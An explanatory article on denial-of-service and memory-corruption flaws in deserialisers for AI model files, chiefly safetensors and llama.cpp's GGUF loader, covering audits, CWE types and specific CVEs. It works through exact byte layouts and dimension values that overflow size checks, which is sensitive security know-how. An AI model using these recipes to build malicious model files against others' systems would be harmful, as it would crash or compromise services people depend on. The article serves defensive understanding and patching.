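# How malformed model files and agent messages crash or exhaust the software that reads them

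## How bytes become objects, and how reading them can exhaust a machine

Programs that run AI models turn bytes they receive into objects in memory. Model weights come as files from public hubs, numerical inputs reach a server over the network, and software agents exchange messages with the tools they call. The code that does this conversion is a *deserialiser*, also called a parser or a loader when it reads a file. A malformed input of a few dozen bytes can make it request terabytes of memory, call itself until its stack is full, wait forever, or read and write outside its allocated memory. The usual result is *denial of service*, in which the program crashes, hangs or runs out of resources, so others cannot use it.

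*Serialisation* writes an object out as a sequence of bytes, and deserialisation rebuilds the object from those bytes. Developers serialise a model so that they can share it and reuse it without retraining. The resulting file, a *checkpoint*, holds the model's weights and the metadata that a program needs to load them.

### One tensor, byte by byte

A checkpoint consists almost entirely of *tensors*. A tensor is an array of numbers with a shape (its dimensions) and a data type, which sets how many bytes each number takes. The model-hub company Hugging Face designed the safetensors format, which is simple enough to write out by hand. According to the format's documentation, *Crate safetensors*, a file has three parts: eight bytes that give the header's length, a *header* that describes the data in the text notation JSON, and the data itself.

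Take a tensor named "w" with two rows and three columns, holding 1, 2 and 0.5 in the first row and −1, 0 and 4 in the second. In the type F16 each number takes two bytes. The whole file is 77 bytes long:

| Position | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | `39 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | Header length: 39 in hexadecimal is 57 |
| 8–64 | `{"w":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,12]}}` | Name, data type, shape, and where the data begin and end |
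| 65–76 | `00 3C 00 40 00 38 00 BC 00 00 00 44` | The six numbers, row by row |

The format puts the least significant byte first, so 57 appears as 39 followed by zeros, and the number 1, whose F16 pattern is 3C00, appears as 00 3C. The offsets count from the start of the data, not the file, and the second offset points one place past the last byte. A loader reads the first eight bytes and then the 57-byte header, which specifies which bytes belong to "w" and how to interpret them.

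The size of a tensor is the product of its dimensions times the bytes per number:

size = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ × bytes per number

For "w" that is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 bytes. A more realistic weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, at two bytes each, takes 33,554,432 bytes, or 32 MiB. Safetensors allows two edge cases that programmers can easily forget. A tensor with a dimension of zero has an entry in the header but no data. A tensor with an empty shape holds a single number, because a product with no factors is 1.

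The example gives the size of "w" three times. The shape and data type imply 12 bytes, the offsets imply 12 bytes, and 12 bytes remain in the file after the header. The first two are *declared sizes*, meaning lengths, counts or shapes that the input gives for its own data and that may be false. Suppose somebody changes the shape from [2,3] to [2000000,3000000] and corrects the header length to match. The file grows by only 12 bytes, to 89, but the shape now implies 12 terabytes of data. A loader that compares the shape with the offsets will reject the file, but only if it compares them before allocating the memory.

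### How reading fails

Several of the failures below have standard labels in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of software and hardware flaws. MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes the entries, which contain short worked examples.

The simplest failure is to allocate a declared size before checking it. MITRE's *CWE-789*, the entry on excessive memory allocation, shows a program that reads a number from an untrusted source and allocates that many bytes. The value 12345678, read as hexadecimal, leads to an allocation of 305,419,896 bytes, about 291 MiB. A program can also produce an excessive size itself. If a length calculation gives 5 − 6 = −1 and the program stores the result in an unsigned 32-bit integer, the length becomes 4,294,967,295.

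The *amplification factor* is the memory that the reader uses because of an input, divided by the bytes that the sender supplied. If MITRE's number arrives in a four-byte field, the factor is about 76 million. For the altered tensor it would be about 135 billion, provided the machine could supply 12 terabytes. The factor has no natural ceiling, since every further digit in a declared size multiplies the request by ten. However, a program may not use all the memory it requests. Linux often grants a large request but provides physical memory only as the program writes to it, so a huge allocation may do little harm until the loader starts to fill it.

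A large declared size can also cause a program to allocate too little memory. *Integer overflow* occurs when the result of a calculation does not fit in its storage and wraps around to a wrong, often small, number. MITRE's *CWE-190* gives an example from version 3.3 of OpenSSH, a program for remote login. The code read a count of responses from the network and multiplied it by four, the size of a pointer in bytes. If the count is 1,073,741,824, the product is 2³², which is one more than 32 bits can hold, so the stored result is 0. The program then allocates an empty buffer and writes the responses past its end.

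The same mistake can occur with tensor shapes, because the program multiplies several numbers that the input chooses. A shape of [65537, 65536] with one byte per element needs 4,295,032,832 bytes, but 32-bit arithmetic gives 65,536. Wider integers only raise the threshold, since 2³² × 2³² wraps to 0 in 64 bits. A limit on the total does not help if the program checks it after multiplying, because the wrapped value of 65,536 passes any sensible limit. MITRE lists wrong security decisions about quotas and allocation limits among the consequences of overflow.

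Nesting exhausts a different resource, the call stack, which is an area of memory of fixed and modest size. Many deserialisers handle a list inside a list by calling themselves, and each unfinished call keeps a small record on the stack. If each record takes 128 bytes and the stack holds 8 MiB, a 64 KiB message of 65,536 opening brackets fills it. The usual defence is a *recursion limit*, the greatest depth of nesting that a deserialiser accepts. MITRE's *CWE-674*, on uncontrolled recursion, rates an end condition such as a depth check as moderately effective and a larger stack as a limited remedy. The latter rating is fair, because an attacker can fill a stack twice the size by sending twice as many brackets. A cap on message length is not always enough either. In one case that MITRE lists, pointers refer to themselves, so a short input leads to endless depth.

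Some formats don't declare a size. A message may end at a delimiter, such as a line break, and the reader stores incoming data until the delimiter arrives. A sender who transmits one megabyte per second and never sends the line break fills 3.6 GB in an hour. The amplification factor is close to 1, so the sender must transmit about as much data as the reader stores, but no single step looks wrong. MITRE's *CWE-770*, the entry for allocation without limits, describes a similar case in which a server copies data from a network connection to a file until the data stop. Each read has a maximum size but the total does not, so the disk fills up.

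A small compressed file can exhaust a machine's memory when it is unpacked. DEFLATE, the usual compression method in zip files, can shrink very repetitive data by a factor of roughly 1,000, so one megabyte can unpack to about a gigabyte. Hugging Face lists vulnerability to such "zip bombs" as a drawback of npz, the archive format of the numerical library NumPy. Sparse data, which record only non-zero entries, can expand much further. A matrix of one million by one million with a single non-zero entry needs two eight-byte positions and one four-byte value, or 20 bytes plus its shape. Written out in full, it takes 4 terabytes. Such files may declare every size correctly and follow every rule of the format, so only a cap on the expanded size stops the reader in time.

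Finally, an input can set how many times a loop runs. A four-byte count can be as high as 4,294,967,295, and that many repetitions take about seven minutes at ten million per second. At the same speed, the largest eight-byte count would take some 58,000 years. Normally the loop stops early because each repetition consumes some input and the input runs out. This doesn't happen when an element takes no bytes, as with an empty tensor's data, or when the code does not check for the end of the input. Overflow can also make a short loop endless. In another of MITRE's examples, a counter of received bytes wraps round to a lower number and so may never reach the value that ends the loop.

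### Errors, aborts, kills, hangs and corruption

The same malformed input can cause a minor error in one program and an outage in another. In the mildest case, the deserialiser raises an error that its caller can catch, such as Java's OutOfMemoryError or Python's MemoryError. Python also raises a RecursionError when Python function calls nest about 1,000 deep. A well-written server then rejects that request and continues to serve others.

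In an abort, the process terminates itself. A library may trigger this deliberately, for instance when an internal check fails. If a C++ library aborts, a Python error handler wrapped around it never runs, and every other request in that process fails along with the bad one. If the input was a checkpoint that the server loads at start-up, the server crashes again when it restarts automatically.

The operating system can also kill the process, as it does when a program runs past the end of its stack into memory it isn't allowed to access. When the whole machine runs short of memory, Linux kills a process, which may not be the one that read the malformed input. MITRE therefore recommends using the operating system to limit how much memory a program can use. The program may still crash, but the damage to the rest of the machine stays small.

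When a program hangs, it neither reports an error nor exits. A supervisor that restarts only dead processes therefore leaves it running, while a thread or processor core stays busy or a client keeps waiting.

Memory corruption is the most serious of these outcomes. The program writes beyond its buffer into adjacent memory, and may crash immediately, crash much later, or keep running with wrong data. An attacker who controls what the program writes can sometimes make it run their own code. Reading outside the buffer doesn't change memory, but it can disclose other users' data.

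Developers and security researchers look for such inputs by *fuzzing*, running a program on many generated or mutated inputs to find those that make it fail. MITRE rates fuzzing as highly effective for detecting excessive allocation but only "opportunistic" for detecting missing limits in general, where a single input may not cause a visible failure.

### Formats that run code by design

Some formats also contain instructions, though none of the problems above require them. Pickle, Python's built-in serialisation format, stores steps for rebuilding an object. Those steps can call arbitrary functions, so a malicious file can execute commands even if the loader has no bugs. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) lists several common ways of saving models that share this problem, including the standard save function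 of the machine-learning library PyTorch. The remedy is to restrict which functions the steps can call, or to use a format without such steps, because better size checks do not prevent these attacks.

The two problems are easy to confuse in statistics. In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) classified 529 publicly reported vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects for large language models. They put 28 under insecure deserialisation in model loading, which is largely the pickle problem, and six under memory corruption in model parsing. Even the smaller group is mixed, because its leading example normally causes a crash without corrupting anything. In that example, a memory allocation fails and the program then follows a null pointer, an address that points nowhere. Another nine vulnerabilities are labelled CWE-770, in a separate part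 of the classification for ordinary software flaws. These counts cover only flaws that people found and disclosed, and pickle has had a great deal of attention, so they are a poor guide to how many parsing flaws exist.

### Who supplies the bytes

An attacker can work from three positions. The first is as the publisher of a model. Casey and colleagues counted 996,939 model repositories on Hugging Face's hub in August 2024, and a publisher there only has to wait for someone to download and open the file. The victim can also be an automated service. Hugging Face runs one that converts PyTorch models to safetensors, and anyone can request a conversion for any public repository.

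A client of an inference server, the program that runs a model for others, can send a request containing a tensor or some text at any time, and can send it again after every restart. Many such servers are open to the internet. Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 reachable services and reported that 45.6% had at least one remotely exploitable vulnerability. Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify account for over 90% of the vulnerable services. The 45.6% figure covers flaws of every kind, from path traversal to missing access control, so it is better evidence of how exposed and outdated these installations are than of how often a malformed message would crash one.

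When an AI agent connects to somebody else's remote tool server to search a database or book a flight, the agent's own software has to read the reply. Programmers who distrust incoming requests may forget that responses are untrusted input too.

### CVE, CWE and CVSS

In public records of these flaws, a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one vulnerability in particular software, and a CWE number gives the type of flaw. A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates severity on a scale up to 10.

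According to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, published by the US standards institute NIST, MITRE and a network of authorised organisations, including software vendors, assign CVE numbers. Each record must describe the type of vulnerability, the vendor and the affected code, and the person who reported the flaw may supply that description. A record can be tagged DISPUTED if the vendor contests the flaw's validity, while REJECTED marks a number that an assigning organisation has refused. A CVE number is therefore good evidence that somebody reported a flaw and that the report passed a vetting process, but it does not show that the software's developers agree the flaw is valid.

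NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds CWE labels, scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. It used to try to analyse every record. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would prioritise certain groups, including vulnerabilities that attackers already exploit and those in software the federal government uses. It also stopped routinely adding its own score when the organisation that assigned the CVE had already supplied one. The only score for a flaw in a model loader may now come from the vendor.

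The four CWE entries overlap, so searching for only one will miss related cases. CWE-770 covers any allocation without a limit on size or number, and CWE-789 is a subset of it for single allocations whose size comes from the input. CWE-190 covers integer overflow, and CWE-674 covers uncontrolled recursion. One missing check can fall under two entries. For example, MITRE cites a Python image library that did not limit the number of bands in an image, where a large number led to either excessive memory use or an integer overflow.

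A CVSS score starts from base metrics. In version 4, according to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, these include where the attacker must be (on the network, nearby, on the machine itself or in physical contact with it), whether a user has to do something, and how much the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. A pure crash harms only availability. A crash that any network client can trigger will normally score higher than the same crash when a user first has to open a file. NIST assumes the worst case when information is missing, which raises scores, and it assigns a 10.0 when a vendor gives no details. The base score doesn't account for whether anyone is attacking the flaw or what the affected machine is used for. Rapid7 (2023) therefore noted, when version 4 was in preparation, that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to measure risk.

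## Safetensors: a format designed to limit what a file can demand

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 to store models in files that, unlike pickle files, can't run code. By March 2025, 621,008 of the 1,492,435 models on its hub (42%) carried the safetensors tag, according to *Speeding up Model Loading with fastsafetensors* (2025). The project moved to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in 2026. Hugging Face promised in its announcement, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), that the format would stay the same.

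Hugging Face also aimed to make it "almost impossible" to use a malicious file for denial of service. According to its documentation, the header cannot exceed 100 MB and tensors cannot overlap, so loading a file should never take more memory than the size of the file, which would make the amplification factor at most 1.

### What the reference reader checks

The reference reader is a Rust library, which Python programs call through a thin layer of bindings. Its checks are in one source file, *safetensors/tensor.rs*, on docs.rs. Version 0.7.0 makes them in the following order, shown here for the 77-byte file with the tensor "w":

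| Check | Values for "w" | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The file has at least 8 bytes | 77 | Reading a length that isn't there |
| The header length is at most 100,000,000 | 57 | Parsing an enormous JSON text |
| The header fits inside the file | 8 + 57 = 65, at most 77 | Reading past the end of the file |
| The header is valid text and JSON, with a known data type and whole, non-negative numbers | F16, [2,3], [0,12] | Nonsense values in later arithmetic |
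| The first tensor starts at 0, each later one starts where the last ended, and none ends before it starts | 0 to 12 | Overlaps, gaps and negative sizes |
| The dimensions and the bits per number multiply without overflow | 2 × 3 × 16 = 96 bits | Integer overflow |
| The result is a whole number of bytes and equals the offset range | 12 = 12 | A shape that claims more data than the tensor has |
| Header and tensors together fill the file exactly | 8 + 57 + 12 = 77 | Missing data and extra data at the end |

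The multiplications are *checked*, meaning they fail instead of returning a wrapped number when the product does not fit in 64 bits. None of these steps allocates memory for tensor data. If they all succeed, the reader returns views, which are references to the file's own bytes.

The altered "w" from the previous section fails the comparison with the offsets because its shape implies 12 terabytes. If an attacker changes the offsets to match, the tensor ends far beyond the end of the file and fails the last check. To pass, the attacker would have to supply a 12-terabyte file.

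The ban on overlaps matters because a header entry takes up little space. Without the ban, about 100 KB of header could hold 1,000 entries that all point to the same one-gigabyte block, and a program that copied each tensor would need a terabyte. One of the library's tests uses a file with ten tensors that all point to the same 16 bytes, and the reader has to reject it.

The addition in the last check is not protected against overflow, but this is harmless in a release build. A wrapped sum would always be smaller than the header length plus eight, and the reader has already checked that the file is at least that long, so the sum cannot equal the file's length.

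Even without the 100 MB cap on header size, this reader would reject a tiny file that declares a huge header, because the header would not fit inside the file. The cap therefore does less than PyTorch's *Safetensors* page suggests by presenting it as the format's protection against denial of service. The cap matters more for a reader that receives the file as a stream and reserves space for the header before the header arrives. The docs.rs source code for *anamnesis 0.4.6*, an independent Rust reader, gives this as the reason for its own cap and notes that the specification sets no maximum. Hugging Face's documentation lists the limit among the library's benefits, not the format's rules, so a reader without a cap breaks no written rule.

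### The audit of March 2023

Several of these checks were added after a review by the security company Trail of Bits. The research group EleutherAI commissioned the review with Hugging Face and Stability AI, and two consultants examined the library from 20 to 24 March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings: none of high severity, three medium, three low, three informational and one undetermined. The consultants rated memory safety as strong, but arithmetic, data handling and documentation as weak.

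The reader didn't compare the offsets with the actual size of the data (Finding 1). A file with an empty data section therefore loaded normally, and the program *panicked* when it first used a tensor. A panic stops a Rust program when it cannot safely continue, so the attacker can cause a crash but gets no access to neighbouring memory.

The opposite case, a file with extra bytes at the end, allowed *polyglots*, files that are valid in two formats at once. A scanner might approve such a file as a safetensors model, while another program loads it as a Keras model with a backdoor. The auditors built polyglots with the Keras, PDF, ZIP and TFRecords formats. The PDF of their report is also a working ZIP archive that contains the four examples.

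The start of the file offered another way to make a polyglot. Many formats begin with a *signature*, a fixed sequence of bytes that identifies them, whereas a safetensors file begins with its header length, a number that the file's author chooses. The four-byte signature of a ZIP file, followed by four zero bytes, gives a header length of 67,324,752, which is below the cap. The opening characters of a PDF give a length of about 4 × 10¹⁸, which the reader rejects. The auditors warned Hugging Face to consider such signatures if it ever changed the cap.

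Hugging Face responded to the finding by requiring the tensors to fill the file exactly. This rule doesn't prevent all polyglots, although the documentation says it does. ZIP readers accept unrelated data before an archive, and a tensor can hold any bytes, so someone can declare a ZIP archive as a tensor of unsigned bytes at the end of the file and pass every check. However, the archive now has to be listed in the header under a tensor name, where a scanner or a person can notice it.

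Finding 2 was the integer overflow described in the previous section. Rust normally checks multiplication for overflow in debug builds but not in release builds. In a release build, a tensor with two dimensions of 2³² would have a calculated size of 0 and match an empty range of data. The program would accept the file and could panic later, when it took a slice of the tensor. Hugging Face switched to checked multiplication. It now tests one case where the product of the dimensions overflows and another where the overflow happens only at the next step, when the reader multiplies by the bits per number.

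Finding 3 concerned tensors with a dimension of zero. The auditors recommended rejecting them, and Hugging Face did so, but it reversed the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce such tensors. Some risk remains for programs that use the shape. A tensor with the shape [0, 1000000000000] needs no data and passes every check, but a loop over its second dimension alone would run a trillion times. The reader multiplies the dimensions from left to right, so it accepts [0, 2³², 2³²] but rejects [2³², 2³², 0], because the product overflows before it reaches the zero.

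Trail of Bits reviewed the repairs on 26 April 2023 and counted nine of the ten findings as resolved, all except the one on zero-sized tensors. Some were resolved without changing the safetensors reader. For a script that converts PyTorch files and could run malicious pickle code, Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message, and for ambiguous JSON it improved the documentation. Trail of Bits also counted missing range checks in the slicing code as resolved, but a user later reported a panic from an out-of-range index in the same source file, according to Ecosyste.ms' *huggingface/safetensors issues and pull requests*.

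The sponsors treated the audit result as grounds for making safetensors the default. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* stressed that the auditors had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. This was accurate and answered the main worry about pickle. The result is weaker evidence that safetensors resists denial of service, since two of the three medium-severity findings were ways to make the reader panic and the third was that nobody had properly tested it on hostile files.

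### Property testing

That third medium finding, number 5, concerned the test suite. The existing tests ran more than 87% of the library's lines, but few of them supplied a malformed file. Among other remedies, the auditors recommended *property testing*. An ordinary test compares the result for one input with a known answer, while a property test states a rule that should hold for every input. A framework then generates random inputs to find one that breaks the rule, and reduces any it finds to a minimal input that still breaks it.

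The auditors tested whether saving a set of tensors and loading it again returned the same tensors. Their generator chose a number of tensors, gave each one a random data type and shape, then laid out the offsets one after another. They ran the test on 100 random sets with the Rust framework proptest, and used the Python framework Hypothesis to write the same test for NumPy arrays.

Hugging Face's code now includes almost the same Rust test, which generates 20 random sets of tensors per run. Each set has at most seven tensors, and each tensor has at most seven dimensions of size 1 to 7. According to a comment in the code, the generator leaves out empty shapes and zero sizes. The test can catch mistakes in saving and loading, but it could not have found the overflow or the missing length check, because every file it produces is small and valid.

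Hand-written tests cover malformed files, including one that stops two bytes early, one with text added at the end, and one whose header length is far above the cap. Such tests mostly guard against failures somebody has already thought of. Fuzzers look for unknown failures by testing whether any sequence of bytes produces either tensors or an ordinary error, and never a panic. The library already had fuzzers when the audit began.

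### The case for and against a JSON header

Finding 7 concerned duplicate keys in the JSON header. The JSON standards do not specify what a parser should do when the same key appears twice. Python's built-in parser keeps the last value, while buger/jsonparser, a popular Go parser, keeps the first. This can cause a *parser differential*, in which two deserialisers for the same format read the same bytes differently.

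The size checks do not always catch duplicate entries. Suppose a header lists two tensors of the same size, then lists both again with their offsets swapped. The tensors are contiguous and fill the file whether a reader keeps the first entries or the last, so every check passes. But a reader that keeps the first entries and one that keeps the last load the data under opposite names. Someone who tests the model in one program would learn little about how it behaves in the other.

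Hugging Face's reference reader appears to accept duplicate tensor names, although the safetensors specification now forbids duplicate keys and warns that "not all parsers may respect this". Dahlgren and colleagues wrote that the reader rejects duplicate keys because serde, the Rust library that parses its JSON, rejects them. In version 0.7.0 of the reader, serde does reject a repeated field inside a tensor's entry, such as two data types. But the tensor names go into an ordinary hash map, where serde by default lets a later entry overwrite an earlier one. The safetensors library has no test for duplicate names.

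The reference reader is also looser than the specification about how the header begins. The specification requires an opening brace, but the reader's code for checking this is inactive, with a note to add the check in version 0.4.0, which CERN's package index dates to October 2023. A header that starts with a space therefore loads in the reference reader, but a reader that enforced the rule would refuse it.

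The auditors recommended replacing JSON in the next version of the format with a custom binary encoding specified in Kaitai Struct, a language for describing binary formats whose compiler generates parsers in many programming languages. Independently written readers would then no longer depend on how a particular JSON library handles duplicate keys, unusual escapes or very large numbers. Large numbers are a practical problem because many JSON parsers store every number as a 64-bit floating-point value, which cannot represent every whole number above 2⁵³ exactly.

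They also advised adding a signature and a version number. When Casey and colleagues sorted model files by format, they could recognise NumPy and HDF5 files from the first few bytes, but safetensors had no signature, so they had to read the length and check that well-formed JSON followed. A signature would also prevent the header length from being mistaken for another format's signature, although it would not stop someone from storing a ZIP archive in a tensor.

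mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* (2024) makes a related criticism and proposes a signature and version at the start of the file, with the metadata at the end. A program could then write the tensors in a single pass and record their positions as it went. Safetensors has to count offsets from the start of the data because of a circular dependency. The offsets are decimal text in the header, so a larger offset can make the header longer, which would move the data and change the offsets again.

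Hugging Face defends JSON on the grounds that people can read it and that parsing it takes far less time than loading the tensors, but also calls the choice "pretty arbitrary". Compatibility is now a stronger argument, because a new encoding would require changes to every reader while hundreds of thousands of models remained in the old one. A binary header would also need checks, since its lengths and counts can be false and it can repeat a tensor name just as easily. A strict specification and a shared collection of invalid files that every reader must reject would provide most of the benefit without a new format. The auditors recommended both, and the remaining gaps between the specification and the reference reader suggest that this work is unfinished.

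### Large headers under the cap

A header that follows all the rules can also take a lot of computing resources to read. *Vulnerability Report*, by PhonkAlphabet, describes a file with 100,000 tensor entries and claims that loading it can exhaust the processor and memory and crash an inference server. The report is right that the reader limits the size of the header but not the number of tensors, but it gives no measurements of time or memory.

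A rough calculation suggests a smaller problem. The shortest practical entry takes about 55 bytes, so 100,000 entries need at least 5.5 MB, or perhaps 10 MB with ordinary names. A fast JSON parser should process that in well under a second. A full 100 MB header has room for about 1.8 million entries, and if they all describe empty tensors, the file needs no tensor data. Each entry may occupy several hundred bytes in memory once the reader has built its strings, lists and hash maps, so the total could be around a gigabyte, or about 10 times the size of the file.

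Hugging Face's claim that loading never takes more memory than the file's size is therefore true of tensor data but not of the header. An extra gigabyte and a few seconds are unlikely to matter to someone who loads models of many gigabytes. A service that inspects the headers of many uploaded files at once is more vulnerable, and limiting the number of tensors would be a simple remedy. PhonkAlphabet also blames deep nesting, but serde's JSON parser stops at 128 levels by default.

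### Flaws in particular readers

The bloated header is a weakness of the format, because the file is valid and any compliant reader has to process it. Most other recent reports concern files that the specification forbids and the reference reader rejects. In those cases, the flaw is in the reader that accepts the file or handles it badly.

Gachara (2026), in *safetensors-poc*, found an unchecked multiplication in the reference library's function for creating a view from a shape and some data. The flaw is in a development version of 0.8.0, and the same line is in the source of 0.7.0. Given two dimensions of 2³² and no data, the function accepts them, and the program panics when it later takes a slice. A malformed file cannot trigger the flaw, because the library does not call this function when it loads a file. It builds those views directly, after checked calculations. Only a program that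 passes an untrusted shape to the function by some other route is at risk. Gachara's severity score of 7.5 assumes an attack over the network with no action by a user, which few programs would permit. The flaw is still worth fixing, and the fix takes only a few lines.

Fastsafetensors is a separate loader designed to start large models faster. *fastsafetensors header DoS* reports that a file of about 80 bytes with an invalid data type makes the loader raise a Python ValueError that it does not catch. The report lists the inference servers vLLM and SGLang as affected if an operator has configured them to use this loader. The reference reader also rejects such a file, but returns its own error for an invalid header. The difference is small because the calling program can catch a ValueError, and a server that starts with an unusable model has nothing to serve anyway. The flaw would matter more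 in a program that loads models on request and handles only the loader's own errors.

The flaws reported in safetensors-cpp, an independent reader in C and C++, are more serious, because an error that causes a panic in Rust can corrupt memory in those languages. *Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files* describes a 128-byte file containing a tensor whose three dimensions multiply to about 3.7 × 10²⁷. In 64-bit arithmetic the product wraps to 4. At four bytes per number, the tensor appears to need 16 bytes, which matches its offsets, so the library's validation function accepts it. The report's arithmetic is correct, and Trail of Bits had found the same check missing from the Rust reader three years before Gachara's report.

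The report rates the flaw as high severity, but the invalid write in its demonstration happens in the reporter's own test program, not in safetensors-cpp. That program reserves 16 bytes, based on the wrapped size, and then loops over the first dimension, which is more than four million. Real software could make the same mistake, since it has good reason to trust a shape that has passed validation. A December 2024 copy of the project's README, in Ecosyste.ms' *Header-only safetensors loader and saver in C++*, lists a strict check of shape sizes among the tasks still to do, although it also describes the reader as secure and tested with a fuzzer.

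A later report, *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC*, describes a flaw in the project's newer interface for C programs. Its 75-byte test file declares a million four-byte numbers but contains only four bytes of data. The function that returns a tensor's data checks where the data start, but not where they end or whether their size matches the declared shape. It returns a pointer without a length, so a program that relies on the shape reads past the end of the buffer.

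The library has a validation function that would reject this file, but only the project's own tests call it. The project's fuzzer covers only the older C++ interface. The reporter notes that the flaw permits reading but not writing, and found no software that uses the new interface. They suggest that the loading functions validate every file. The Rust reader already does this, so a program cannot obtain a tensor from a file that has failed the checks.

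## GGUF: sizes computed from a header in llama.cpp and Ollama

The worst safetensors-cpp flaw came from calculating a size from a file without checking for overflow. The same mistake has recurred in llama.cpp, a far more widely used C and C++ engine that runs language models on people's own computers. According to *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026), llama.cpp is the backend of Ollama, LM Studio, Jan, GPT4All and hundreds of smaller projects. Its model files use GGUF, a binary format that stores the weights with metadata such as the model's architecture and vocabulary. Most sizes in a GGUF header are plain 64-bit numbers, so declaring an enormous tensor takes no more bytes than declaring a small one.

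### From header to allocation

Written as GGUF, the tensor "w" from the earlier examples takes 128 bytes instead of 77. A copy of the loader's source code from April 2026, on Hugging Face, reads the fields in this order:

| Position | Content | Value for "w" |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Signature | `GGUF` |
| 4–7 | Version | 3 |
| 8–15 | Number of tensors | 1 |
| 16–23 | Number of metadata entries | 0 |
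| 24–32 | Length of the tensor's name, then the name | 1, `w` |
| 33–36 | Number of dimensions | 2 |
| 37–52 | Dimensions, in reverse order | 3, 2 |
| 53–56 | Data type | F16 |
| 57–64 | Where the tensor starts in the data section | 0 |
| 65–95 | Padding | |
| 96–127 | Data | 12 bytes of numbers, 20 of padding |

A real model also has metadata entries, which come before the tensor descriptions. Each entry has a key, a type and a value, and an array value also includes its element count. The loader rejects arrays inside arrays. The optional entry `general.alignment` sets the *alignment*, a power of two that is normally 32. The data section and every tensor in it must start at a multiple of the alignment, which is why "w" has so much padding.

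No field gives the total size of the data, so the loader has to calculate it. It works out each tensor's size from the shape and type, rounds it up to the alignment, and adds it to a running total. Each tensor's declared start must equal the total so far, which rules out gaps and overlaps. Finally the loader adds some memory for its own records of the tensors:

allocation = records + padded size₁ + padded size₂ + … + padded sizeₙ

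The loader requests that much memory and copies the data section into it. If the caller turns on `no_alloc`, the loader instead allocates only the records, and the caller fetches the tensor data later by its own method.

Unlike the safetensors reference reader, this loader rejects duplicate tensor names. It finds them by comparing each name with every earlier one. A file of about 30 MB can describe a million tensors, which would take half a trillion comparisons to check.

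### Overflows in the size calculation

In February 2024, Cisco's security research group disclosed an integer overflow in llama.cpp, which multiplied by the number of tensors given in a file's header (Talos, 2024). The overflow could make llama.cpp write past a buffer on the heap, the area of memory where programs keep most of their larger objects. The loader now limits the number of tensors before multiplying by it. Three later vulnerabilities affected other parts of the size calculation.

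In CVE-2025-53630, which OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) dates to July 2025, the running total of tensor sizes overflowed. The project's GitHub advisory includes the log of a test file with two tensors, whose declared sizes are 13 × 2⁶⁰ bytes and 3 × 2⁶⁰ + 1,024 bytes. Their sum is 2⁶⁴ + 1,024, so the stored total wraps around to 1,024. The loader allocates about a kilobyte for the data and then sets each tensor's address to the start of that buffer plus the tensor's declared offset. The second tensor's address is about 15 quintillion bytes past the start of the buffer, and the test program crashed when it tried to read there.

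That address is too far away to belong to any process, so the test file can only cause a crash. With other sizes, a tensor could begin inside the small buffer and extend past its end into the program's other data. Before adding the next tensor's size, the repaired loader compares it with the largest 64-bit number minus the total so far. This subtraction can't wrap, so the check is reliable.

However, this was an *incomplete fix*, because it closed the reported path to the flaw but left another open. The loader now checked that the total of the tensor sizes fit in 64 bits, but it then added the memory for its records without checking the new sum. For example, if the records need 736 bytes and the file declares 2⁶⁴ − 32 bytes of data, the data size passes the check, but the sum wraps around to 704 bytes.

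This second flaw, CVE-2026-27940, let an attacker use a file to write at least 528 bytes of their choice past the end of the buffer, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026). Although the declared size was enormous, `fread`, the C function that copies the data, stops when the file ends, so the attacker could also control how many bytes went past the buffer.

The developers fixed the flaw in build b8146. Its release notes, *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8146*, also list overflow checks in the function that places objects inside the allocated memory. The loader gained another check around this time. A September 2025 copy of the reader in Firefox's source code, on Searchfox, passes the declared size straight to `fread`, while the April 2026 version first compares it with the number of bytes left in the file. The newer version would therefore not copy 2⁶⁴ − 32 bytes even if the allocation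 size had wrapped.

In CVE-2026-33298 the size of a single tensor was wrong before any addition took place. The function `ggml_nbytes` calculates it from *strides*, the distances in bytes between neighbouring numbers along each dimension:

size = bytes per number + (d₁ − 1) × stride₁ + (d₂ − 1) × stride₂ + …

GitHub's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026) describes a tensor of 1,024 × 1,024 × (2⁴² + 1) four-byte numbers. Its strides are 4, 4,096 and 4,194,304 (2²²) bytes. The third dimension contributes 2⁴² × 2²² = 2⁶⁴ bytes, which wraps to 0. The remaining terms add up to 4 + 4,092 + 4,190,208 = 4,194,304 bytes, so the computed size is 4 MiB instead of about 18 exabytes.

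The loader already checked that a tensor had fewer than 2⁶³ elements. This tensor has slightly more than 2⁶², so it passed, although at four bytes each its elements need more than 2⁶⁴ bytes. The current loader divides the largest possible size in bytes by the bytes per element and compares the result with the element count. The advisory gives b7824 as the first patched build but lists only builds before b7437 as affected. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-33298 llama.cpp* (2026) treats all builds before b7824 as vulnerable, which is the safer reading.

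According to one report on Hugging Face, *GGUF ggml_nbytes Integer Overflow PoC*, this repair is incomplete too, because a 192-byte file can make `ggml_nbytes` return 4 bytes for a quantised tensor of about 576 petabytes. Quantised models store low-precision numbers in blocks, and the common type Q4_0 packs 32 numbers into 18 bytes.

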